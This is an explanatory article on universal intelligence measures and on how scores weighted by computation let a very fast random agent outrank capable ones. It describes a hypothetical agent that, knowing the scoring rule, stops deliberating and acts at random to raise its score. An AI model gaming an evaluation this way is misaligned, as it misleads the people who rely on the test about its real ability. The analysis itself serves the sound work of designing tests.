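# Computational resource limits in universal intelligence measures, and the fast random agent that exploits resource-weighted scores

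## Universal intelligence and the resources it leaves out

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person, achieves goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed it as a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They condensed about 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (the count is from Legg and Veness (2011), *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*) into one sentence: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula, written Υ (upsilon), adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, and gives simple environments more weight.

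The formula has no term for computation, so an agent's score is the same whether it thinks for a microsecond or for years before each action. A test based on Υ has to account for computation somehow if it is to end, and some ways of doing so give a high score to an agent that acts very fast and at random.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter took their setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical signal of success. The agent picks an action from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down. The environment then returns an observation, which is what the agent perceives, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Each such exchange is called an interaction. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rule for assigning rewards, so this one goal can stand for winning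 a game, solving a puzzle or finding food.

The first example is a game with two coins. In each interaction, the environment tosses the coins, and the agent guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The agent then observes how the coins fell and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. An agent that guesses at random is right a third of the time.

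In this literature, a random agent chooses among all available actions with equal probability at every step. Legg and Hutter expect it to have the lowest score of any agent that is not trying to do badly. Its score is still above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does and others reward a lucky guess.

Formally, an agent π is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar rule that returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The environment's rule must be computable, meaning a program could reproduce its probabilities. This requirement doesn't apply to the agent, which could be an incomputable function or a person pushing buttons.

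Interactions in Υ never end. A test that has to finish can instead use episodes, finite runs of interactions after which the environment restarts. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) assume that all environments are episodic, because every known organism has a finite life and it is unclear what behaving well would mean in a task that might never end.

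### The formula and a small worked case

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V_μ(π) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, averaged over the chance events in both. To keep this total finite over endless interactions, Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 altogether.

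K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. The weights therefore favour agents that follow Occam's razor by trying simple explanations first in an unknown environment.

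Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits (chosen to keep the arithmetic easy). Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The agent has three actions: 0, 1 and 2.

- The steady environment offers 1/2 for the first action, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, and pays whenever the action is 1.
- The switching environment, a variant of one that Legg and Hutter use, pays nothing for the first action. It then offers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and pays whenever the action differs from the one before.
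- The coin environment is the game with two fair coins, with prizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for correct guesses.

| Agent | Steady (weight 1/2) | Switching (weight 1/4) | Coins (weight 1/8) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.375 |
| Always plays 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5625 |
| Learner | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8125 |

The learner begins with 1, which loses nothing in any of the three environments. If it then sees coins, it keeps guessing 1. If it sees no coins, it keeps choosing 1 if it received a reward and changes its action every time if it didn't. No agent can score higher across the three environments, because the learner earns the maximum reward in two of them, and in the third no guess about two fair coins is right more than half the time.

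The random agent earns nearly half of the maximum in this example, as one might expect when simple environments dominate. They also dominate the full measure. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) likewise objects that performance in environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines Υ, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

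### Why nobody can compute Υ, and why AIXI comes first

Finding K(μ) requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will stop (this is the halting problem). A search can find shorter descriptions, but it cannot in general establish that none remains. Υ depends on K(μ), so it has the same problem, and it also requires an infinite sum. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that, for a variant in which environments can punish as well as reward, a method for computing even whether an agent's score is positive, negative or zero would solve the halting problem.

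Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition and leaving the test for later. They compare intelligence to randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity of any kind, but nobody can check for every kind, so people check for many. If people redefined randomness as passing those particular checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments and replacing K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, such as Levin complexity.

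Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible Υ. At each step it considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−K(μ)) and by how well it fits the history so far, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Its top score follows almost directly from the definitions, because Υ is a weighted sum of expected rewards. Maximising Υ amounts to maximising expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to those weights, which AIXI does by construction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states as a proposition that a policy has maximal intelligence exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it maximises expected reward under the weights. The learner in the toy case is a Bayes-optimal agent for a world of three environments.

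Nobody can run AIXI over all computable environments because it needs K, which is incomputable. Even if K were known, the calculation over possible futures would be infeasible in practice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also show that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. With a sufficiently bad reference machine, its score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

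### Identical actions, unequal costs

If two agents choose the same action after every possible history, the formula represents both as the same π, even if one takes a second over each action and the other takes a billion years. They therefore earn the same V in every environment and receive the same Υ. The measure counts turns rather than elapsed time and sets no limit on how long a turn can last. Schaul and colleagues list this as one of the two major limitations of Υ, along with incomputability. In their example, one agent needs infinitely more computation than the other, so in practice it would never act, but it still gets the same score.

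Legg and Hutter point out that Υ does test how fast an agent learns from data. In the toy case, half of the available reward depends on a single early action, and an agent that needed fifty interactions to find the pattern would earn almost nothing afterwards. But an agent that learns from few interactions may use any amount of computation on each one, as AIXI shows.

In a test that has to finish, resources come in at four places:

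- the agent's computation, which is the time or the number of processor steps it spends on choosing an action (c, the cost per interaction);
- the environment's computation, which is the time its program needs to produce the next observation and reward;
- the number of interactions, n, that the agent gets in an environment;
- the length of the whole test, T, in seconds or processor steps.

Limiting one of these resources does not limit another. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a test with few environments and few interactions can still take extremely long if the environments respond slowly. They also warn against using too few interactions. A thousand is usually enough for an environment of complexity 5, but in a very complex environment a very intelligent agent might score no better than a random agent because it has too little evidence.

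In a timed test, the number of interactions depends on how long the agent computes before each action. If the environment replies instantly, an agent that takes time c per action gets n = T/c interactions in a test of length T. An agent that takes one second per action gets 3,600 interactions in an hour, while an agent that chooses the same actions but takes a billion years over each gets none. A test with fixed n and no time limit would give both the same score, although the slower agent would take too long to test in practice.

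### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition. They quote four informal definitions that mention limited resources, including Ray Kurzweil's ("the ability to use optimally limited resources") and one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, and judge the addition "to be either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level learning and problem solving more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They describe achieving the most intelligence per unit of computation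 as a key goal of AI, but regard this efficiency as separate from intelligence itself.

Wang responds to the charge in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which counts his own definition as the "wrong" case. It traces the disagreement to the view that intelligence means optimisation, under which a shortage of resources can only be a nuisance. Wang argues that this shortage makes intelligence necessary, and *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) also includes limited resources in a definition of general intelligence meant to establish a consensus.

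Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object from the standpoint of testing. They argue that ignoring computation makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search through all the possibilities might qualify. This does not refute Legg and Hutter's definition, since they had already accepted that consequence. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and Legg and Hutter replied that they do not care whether a successful agent is clever inside or absurdly inefficient. The objection does show that a definition that admits exhaustive search gives little guidance to people who have to build a system that can run in practice.

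Second, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that speed and ability are not independent. Some systems find a reasonable action quickly and improve it given more time, while others produce nothing good until a long time has passed. The first kind seems more adaptable, even when both eventually reach the same answer, but a measure that ignores time cannot distinguish them.

They draw on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in people, which distinguishes speed tests from "potential tests". It puts intelligence tests in the second group because many hard problems seem to defeat a less intelligent person no matter how much time they have. But a typical IQ test gives everyone a fixed time, so speed still affects the score. The comparison applies only partly to machines. People respond on a scale of seconds, as the two authors note, whereas a program may take microseconds or hours, so a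 time limit that barely affects the ranking of humans could decide the ranking of programs.

The rat argument is an objection only to dividing ability by brain size, which would put the rat above the human. A tester could still give both the same hour and count what each achieves. The claim that limits are superfluous holds at most for a definition, because a tester must still decide how long to wait for an answer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that time must be included, either as a limit on the agent's actions or as a component of the final score.

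### Cumulative and average reward

Either choice requires a way to total the agent's rewards. Cumulative reward is the sum of all rewards during a test, V = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Average reward is that sum divided by the number of interactions, v = V/n.

In an example from Legg and Hutter, which of two agents scores higher depends on when one stops counting. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every interaction. The other explores for 80 interactions at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 each time. After 100 interactions, the first agent has a total of about 90 (an average of 0.9) and the explorer has 36 (an average of 0.36). After 1,000, the explorer leads with 936 to about 900. Total and average reward rank the agents the same way when both have had the same number of interactions, but can rank them differently when the numbers differ. For example, an agent that averages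 0.1 over 1,000 interactions earns 100 in total, more than the 90 earned by an agent that averages 0.9 over 100.

Average reward also works badly with the rule that an environment's total reward can't exceed 1, because every agent's average then approaches zero, whether the agent is good or bad. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a robot that always presses the same one of three buttons, while a ball appears at random in one of three cells and pressing the matching button earns a reward. If the reward starts at 1/2 and halves each turn, the robot's cumulative reward approaches 1/3 and its average approaches zero. With a constant reward of 1, its average settles at 1/3, while its cumulative reward grows without limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the cap on total reward and limit the size of each reward instead.

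Schaul and colleagues describe two ways to include the agent's own computation in such a score. The first gives the agent unlimited time and weights its performance by the resources it consumes. The second gives the agent a fixed budget and scores it by the cumulative or average reward it earns within that budget.

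## Unlimited time with performance weighted by resources

The first of these strategies sets no deadline. The tester records the reward an agent earns and the resources it uses, and combines them into a resource-weighted score that falls as resource use rises. Two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score under Υ, but their resource-weighted scores differ if one needs more computation. Schaul and colleagues cite a definition by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a simple example of this strategy.

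### Goertzel's two definitions

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposed two measures. "Pragmatic general intelligence" measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, and "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" measures that ability relative to the computation the agent uses. Goertzel wanted measures that suit humans and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but specialise in particular goals and environments.

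Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates both with formulas. The first measure changes Υ in two ways. It replaces the weights 2^(−K(μ)) with any distribution the tester prefers, so that environments people or robots actually meet can count for more. It also separates goals from environments. In Υ the rule for rewards is part of the environment, whereas Goertzel's agent receives a goal as an input, and the same maze can come with the goal of reaching the exit or of visiting every room. The formula is

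Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g,μ) · τ_{g,μ}(|I|) · V_{μ,g,I}(π),

where the sum runs over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals I (Goertzel writes T for the interval). The symbols have these meanings:

- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment;
- γ(g,μ) is the weight of the goal g in that environment;
- τ_{g,μ}(|I|) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 if it doesn't;
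- V_{μ,g,I}(π) is the total reward the agent can expect during the interval.

The efficient version brings in Q, the amount of resources the agent consumes while pursuing the goal:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g,μ) · τ_{g,μ}(|I|) · (η_{μ,g,I}(Q) / Q) · V_{μ,g,I}(π).

The sum now also runs over all values of Q, and η_{μ,g,I}(Q) is the probability that the agent consumes exactly Q units. Goertzel uses a probability because an agent that acts partly at random may consume a different amount each time. If the agent always consumes the same amount, the last two factors reduce to V/Q, the expected reward per unit of resources.

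Suppose there are two environments. The coin game has weight 0.6 and a single goal, guessing the number of heads, with a reward of 0.1 for each correct guess over ten tosses. A maze has weight 0.4 and two goals, reaching the exit (γ = 0.75) and visiting every room (γ = 0.25), each with a reward of 1. Each goal counts over one interval only. A planner and a reflex agent, both with invented figures, take the test:

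| Goal | Weight (ν · γ) | Planner: V | Planner: Q | Reflex agent: V | Reflex agent: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the heads | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reach the exit | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Visit every room | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

The planner's pragmatic general intelligence is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.68, and the reflex agent's is 0.3 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43. Dividing each term by its Q reverses the order, giving the planner 0.109 and the reflex agent 0.365. Most of the gap comes from the coin game, where both agents guess 1 every time but the planner uses four times the resources.

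When consumption varies between runs, the formula can give a higher score to an agent that succeeds less often. It multiplies the expected reward by the average of 1/Q, and a few runs with very low consumption can make that average large. An agent that always uses 100 units and always gets a reward of 1 scores 0.01. A second agent gives up after one unit, with no reward, in half of its runs and otherwise does the same as the first. Its expected reward is only 0.5, but its average of 1/Q is 0.505, so it scores about 0.25, which is 25 times the first agent's score. A tester can avoid this by dividing each run's reward by that run's consumption before averaging. The second agent then scores 0.005, half as much as the first.

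### Ratio, product and subtraction

If an agent averages a reward of v and uses an average of c units of resources per interaction, then over n interactions it earns nv and uses nc, so Goertzel's V/Q equals v/c. This ratio is one of three basic forms a weighting can take.

The ratio requires no exchange rate between reward and resources. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the ratio fixes the tradeoff between them, because an agent that doubles its resource use must double its reward to keep its score. It also requires a meaningful zero for rewards. An agent with v = 0.1 and c = 1 scores 0.1, below the roughly 0.13 of an agent with v = 0.4 and c = 3. If every environment gave 0.5 more reward per interaction whatever the agent did, the first would score 0.6 and the second 0.3. An agent with a negative average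 reward can even raise its score by wasting computation, since −0.1/10 is greater than −0.1/1.

A product, v · w(c), multiplies the average reward v by a function w that falls as the amount of computation c rises. The ratio v/c is the special case w(c) = 1/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero. With a bounded function such as 1/(1 + c), using very little computation can never raise the score above v. The unit of computation then matters, because this function halves the score at c = 1, and the tester has to decide how much computation that is. If w equals 1 up to some amount of computation and 0 beyond it, the product is equivalent to a deadline.

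ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a product of this kind. It consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. An AI system that completes a level in *a* actions scores min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions a good human player needed. It scores nothing for a level it doesn't complete. If the human needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scores 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 limits the effect of outliers. Without it, a system that found a way to finish a 20-action level in 2 actions would have a ratio of 10, which would outweigh its results on the other levels. The foundation chose to count actions partly because this penalises a system that blindly tries many options. The score doesn't count reasoning between actions, so a system could compute for a week before each move without lowering its score.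 The leaderboard shows the cost of a run on a separate axis.

Subtraction, v − λc, lowers the agent's score by λ for each unit of resources it uses. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) suggests something similar. It defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, and mentions that one could add the efficient use of computation, time and energy "as a regularization term", which in machine learning is usually a penalty added to the quantity a system optimises. Subtraction still works with negative rewards, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. But someone has to choose λ, and if it is too high, an agent that does nothing, using no resources and earning no reward, outscores every agent that tries to earn reward.

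The choice of form and of its constants can decide the ranking. Here a careful agent averages 0.8 at a cost of 4, and a quick one averages 0.5 at a cost of 1:

| Score | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| v/c | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| v/(1 + c) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| v/(1 + c/10) | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| v − 0.05c | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| v − 0.2c | 0.00 | 0.30 |

When resource use is multiplied by λ and subtracted from reward, the careful agent scores higher if λ is below 0.1, because it earns 0.3 more reward but uses 3 more units. We cannot tell from the agents' behaviour whether 0.1 is a fair penalty per unit.

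Schaul and colleagues mention that rewards can reflect resource use, for example when an environment gives a higher reward for an episode that ends sooner. Each environment then sets its own penalty for using resources, so a fire drill could give no reward for a late answer, while a proof task could reward late and early answers equally.

All of these forms measure resource use as a single number. Goertzel merges time, memory and energy into Q "for simplicity", but merging them requires its own exchange rate. Suppose two agents earn the same reward, one with 10 seconds of computation and 1 gigabyte of memory, the other with 2 seconds and 6 gigabytes. If a gigabyte counts as one second, the totals are 11 and 8, and the second agent scores higher. If it counts as three seconds, the totals are 13 and 20, and the first scores higher. Yampolskiy (2011) notes in *Efficiency Theory* that many algorithms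 can save time by using more memory, or save memory by taking more time. A designer who knows the exchange rate can therefore shift an agent's consumption towards whichever resource the test underweights.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the ratio in 2008, two years before Goertzel's paper. Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. The LessWrong rerun of his 28 October 2008 post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, summarises his proposal to measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system. Yudkowsky measures optimization power in bits, according to how rare equally good solutions are. A solution that only one possibility in 2^40 could match is worth 40 bits.

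Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense". Yudkowsky (2008) quotes Hanson's alternative, a production function, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Economists use such functions to describe how much a factory produces with each combination of labour, machines and materials. For a mind, the function would give performance on a task for each combination of computation, memory, other inputs and design features. The partial derivative with respect to one input would then measure how much performance improves when that input increases and the rest stay fixed.

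Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimization by operations is "a very naive method" and gave a case against it. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he guessed that the second was better designed.

Some arithmetic supports his guess. If trying one possibility took a single operation, blind guessing would reach about 40 bits with a trillion operations, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. Doubling the number of guesses would add only one bit. Reaching 80 bits would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. So the ratio can be the same for a mind that does no better than chance and one that does far better.

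Yudkowsky was not convinced that Hanson's derivatives were an improvement, because a partial derivative also divides output by resources, only in small increments. But the increments give information that the totals don't. The blind guesser averages 40 bits over its first trillion operations but gains only one bit from its second trillion, which shows that it searches poorly. Hanson's proposal is weak as a test of intelligence for a different reason, because it produces a curve for each mind but no rule for ranking minds by their curves.

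Weighting performance by resources also requires a list of inputs and their amounts, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make one for a mind. If he writes an essay using a thousand unique memories, none of which can substitute for another, it is unclear how much of a resource he has used. Market prices would supply exchange rates between resources, but they depend on the judgement of the people who trade, and they don't help measure the intelligence of the whole economy. An observer can't infer the rates from the agent's preferences either. A mind that prefers two units of processing to one unit of memory may have found that memory is twice as valuable, or it may be half as good at using processing.

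A commenter named Toby raised a problem with the ratio's numerator, the bits of optimization. If the task is to write ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ, only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. Success therefore counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code achieve it in almost no time. Writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song counts for less, because many more strings qualify, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the pattern, and that an agent that could only guess and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. His answer supports the bit count as a measure of how hard a target is to hit blindly, but an agent that can see the pattern still gets an enormous bit count for a trivial task, and dividing by the few resources it used makes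 its score even larger.

### Ranking minds at equal resources

Yudkowsky still wanted resources to count, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. He argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. This argument compares performance at equal resources, but it doesn't produce a number. He accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

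In his own example, the 40-bit and 80-bit minds used different amounts of computation, so this ordering can't rank them until someone runs one of them with the amount the other used. If the first is a blind guesser, it gets 41 bits with two trillion operations and loses. If it makes good use of extra computation, it might get 90 and win. Another commenter objected at the time that nobody had data on how either mind would do with the other's resources, and suggested treating the ability to benefit from more resources as a separate dimension of intelligence. Yudkowsky's verdict on natural selection is plausible, but it is a conjecture because nobody can give engineers 3.85 billion years.

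Even complete data may not show which of two agents is better overall. One chess program may play better than another when each has a second per move, but worse when each has an hour. A tester who wants to rank them then has to choose a resource budget, which is the second strategy.

*Living Together* (2017) makes the reverse comparison, in which one could judge the agent that uses less resource to be more intelligent if both agents have the same goal and information. Together the two comparisons give a rule that needs no extra runs. One agent outranks another if it earns at least as much, uses no more of any resource, and does strictly better on at least one of these counts. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and Goertzel suggests a version of it as an alternative to his ratio, with time, memory and energy as separate quantities to keep low. The rule requires no exchange rate, but it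 ranks few pairs. For example, it can't rank the 40-bit and 80-bit minds, because one achieved more and the other used less. A very fast random agent could not outrank a slow, capable one under this rule, but the capable agent could not outrank it either.

### The case for weighting

A tester who needs a complete ranking therefore has to choose either a budget or a weighting, and the weighting has advantages. A one-hour limit gives full credit to an agent that solves a problem in 59 minutes and none to an agent that needs 61, whereas a smooth weighting would give them nearly the same score. Dividing reward by time also lets the tester work out when to stop waiting. Suppose the maximum reward for a problem is 1 and the score is reward divided by seconds. If the agent to beat has 0.05, a rival that is still working after 20 seconds can no longer overtake it, because even a perfect answer would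 score less than 1/20. Choosing this ratio over other forms of weighting is still an arbitrary decision, but the tester no longer has to pick a particular time limit.

Weighting also helps testers compare agents of very different speeds. An agent that needs a day to find an excellent first action earns nothing in a one-hour test. Under a ratio or a finite product, it gets a low score that still reflects what it can do and distinguishes it from an agent that never finds an answer.

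The third argument concerns blind search with vast resources. Yampolskiy points out that brute force (exhaustive search) is among the simplest algorithms to design, yet it exactly solves problems that no known fast method can. He proposes defining intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, so brute force itself would show very little intelligence. Legg and Hutter's example of the rat with human abilities is an argument against counting resources in this way, but natural selection is a harder case for their view. Most people who admire the design of an eye would hesitate to call the process that produced it intelligent, in large part because that process took billions of years.

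Dividing performance by resources keeps blind search from scoring well only when the search takes a lot of computation. Two random guesses find something worth about one bit using two operations, which is more than ten billion times the rate of Yudkowsky's 80-bit mind. Schaul and colleagues call an agent that keeps making such guesses at great speed "hyperactive", and they reject weighting performance by resources because of it.

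## The hyperactive random agent

Schaul and colleagues state their objection in a single sentence, in which the hyperactive agent gains by "multiplying the low reward by a large number". They give no example or derivation, but the argument needs three assumptions:

- An agent that acts at random earns a small positive reward, v₀, per interaction.
- It can make each interaction cheaper without lowering v₀, because it doesn't think about what to do.
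- Its score grows without limit as its cost per interaction falls.

The calculation is short for the ratio v/c, which is what Goertzel's formula comes to when an agent's consumption is steady. Suppose a competent agent averages v at cost c, and a random agent averages v₀ at cost d. The random agent scores higher when v₀/d > v/c, which is the same as

c/d > v/v₀.

The left side is how many times faster the random agent is. The right side is how many times more reward the competent agent earns per interaction. For any given pair the right side is a fixed number, and the random agent can exceed it by speeding up. Here the careful and quick agents from the earlier comparison of weightings compete with a random agent that averages 0.01:

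| Agent | Average reward | Cost per interaction | v/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Quick | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Random, 50 times as fast | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Random, 1,000 times as fast | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Random, a million times as fast | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |

For every competent agent, there is a random agent fast enough to outscore it, but no single random agent outscores every possible competent agent, because a competent agent might also be fast. A competent agent that averaged 0.5 while using a millionth of a unit of computation would score 500,000. In practice, random agents have the advantage because picking an action at random takes almost no computation, while working out a good one takes at least some.

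The careful agent could also use this exploit. If it knew how the tester would calculate the score, it could stop deliberating, act at random with a resource use of 0.001 and raise its score from 0.2 to 10. The test would then mostly measure the speed of each agent's hardware. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, expects a child or a chimpanzee to behave similarly in a test that adds up rewards and never takes any away. The subject would act fast but rashly to collect as much as possible, which he calls "hyperactive".

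Fast guessing is sometimes the best way to do a job, and someone could defend the ratio on those grounds. A machine that tries ten random codes a second on a three-dial suitcase lock will open it in 100 seconds on average. The owner would prefer that machine to a locksmith who needs an hour, but few people would call it more intelligent. The objection to the ratio therefore depends on the view that a random agent belongs near the bottom of a scale of intelligence however fast it is. Hernández-Orallo makes this a formal requirement for a test, under which a random agent that acts at a constant rate should have the same expected score whatever the rate and however long the test lasts.

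### Three robots and a ball

Hernández-Orallo gives an example in which the random agent needs only a modest advantage in speed. A ball alternates between two cells, and a robot can press one of three buttons. The first button pays 0.1 if the ball is in the first cell, the second pays 0.1 if it is in the second cell, and the third never pays. The environment replies instantly and the test lasts 30 seconds. He compares a robot that always presses the first button with one that presses at random. The table adds a perfect robot that always presses the right button:

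| Robot | Presses per second | Presses in 30 seconds | Share that pay | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first button | 3 | 90 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| Random | 10 | 300 | 1/3 | 10 |
| Perfect | 3 | 90 | 1 | 9 |

The random robot beats the perfect one because it is more than three times as fast, and the perfect robot earns only three times as much per press. The random robot would win at any rate above nine presses a second. A longer test doesn't help the perfect robot, since with ten times as many seconds the random robot would total 100 and the perfect robot 90.

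This test has a fixed time limit T, but ranking the robots by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by v/c. A robot has time for T/c interactions, so its total reward is T · v/c, and T is the same for every robot. A time limit alone therefore doesn't prevent the exploit if the tester adds up the rewards.

### Students with half an hour

A tester might try to give speed less influence. Hernández-Orallo imagines students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can on a subject new to them. They receive each exercise after finishing the previous one, and immediately learn whether they were right. Student 1 gets 10 of 15 right, student 2 gets 18 of 42, and student 3 gets 4 of 5. Student 4 answers 5,000 exercises at random and gets 50 right.

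Adding up the correct answers puts student 4 first, while averaging puts student 3 first and student 4 last. As a possible compromise, Hernández-Orallo uses (v · √n)/T, where v is the average, n is the number of exercises, and T is the time, 0.5 hours. With the same average and time, doing a hundred times as many exercises raises the score only tenfold.

He then adds student 5, who makes 4,000,000 random attempts and gets 4,000 right, and student 6, who gets 13 of 25 right. His printed scores for the first four students don't follow from his formula:

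| Student | Attempts | Average | Printed score | v · √n/T recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.667 | 2.3 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.429 | 2.26 | 5.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.58 |
| 4 (random) | 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 (random) | 4,000,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.52 | 5.2 | 5.20 |

The layout of the formula doesn't explain the mismatch. If the root covered the whole of n/T, the first four scores would be about 3.7, 3.9, 2.5 and 1.0, and only the last would match. His worked calculations for students 5 and 6 also take the root of n alone. (For student 6 he prints an average of 16/25, but his figure shows 13 correct answers, and 13/25 gives the printed score.)

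Hernández-Orallo says that student 5 gets the best result, which is true of the first five printed scores but not of the recomputed ones. On the recomputed scores, student 5 beats student 3, who got four out of five right, but loses to students 1, 2 and 6. The error affects only how fast the random student has to be to win. With the same average of 1/1000, student 5 would overtake everyone after about 7.7 million attempts, or roughly 4,300 a second, which is possible for a program but not for a human student.

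With the square root, a random agent outscores a competent one only if its advantage in speed exceeds the square of the competent agent's advantage in average reward. Student 2 averages about 429 times as much reward as student 5, so student 5 has to be more than about 184,000 times as fast to outscore it. The square root therefore makes the exploit harder but doesn't rule it out.

The formula has other faults. Student 3 was answering everything correctly after about 10 minutes and student 6 only after about 17, yet student 6 scores higher because they made more attempts. The score also falls as the test gets longer. If student 1 continued at the same rate and average for two hours, their score would drop from 5.16 to 2.58, although the longer test gives better evidence of what they can do. Hernández-Orallo concludes that no formula for combining speed and performance is valid for every task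 and kind of agent.

### How much random action earns

The exploit is easiest when random action earns a large share of the available reward. In the toy case with the steady, switching and coin environments, the random agent has a Υ of 0.375 and the learner has 0.8125. If the tester divided each score by the agent's computing time per interaction, a random agent only 2.2 times as fast as the learner would score higher.

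Many tasks are much harder to do by chance. Suppose a lock has L switches and opens for only one setting, so a random attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−L). A competent agent knows the setting and opens the lock every time, while a random agent makes 2^30 (about a billion) attempts for each one the competent agent makes. With 20 switches, the random agent opens the lock about 1,000 times as often as the competent agent. With 30 switches, they open it equally often, and with 40, the competent agent opens it about 1,000 times as often. A billionfold speed advantage therefore puts the random agent ahead only if L is below 30, or below 15 under the square root.

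This example assumes that the competent agent already knows the setting or can work it out from clues. Without clues, no agent can do better than trying settings until one works. An agent that made one attempt a second and never repeated a setting would need about six days on average to open a lock with 20 switches. Intelligence would help only afterwards, when the agent could keep using the setting that worked.

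Tasks like these may have little influence on Υ, which gives most weight to simple environments. Describing an arbitrary setting of 40 switches takes about 40 bits, so an environment that contains one has a weight of around 2^(−40) or less. But "all switches up" is a short description, and guessing is just as unlikely to find that setting. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so that doing nothing is an optimal policy. They therefore distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty. Low complexity alone doesn't determine whether random action will do well.

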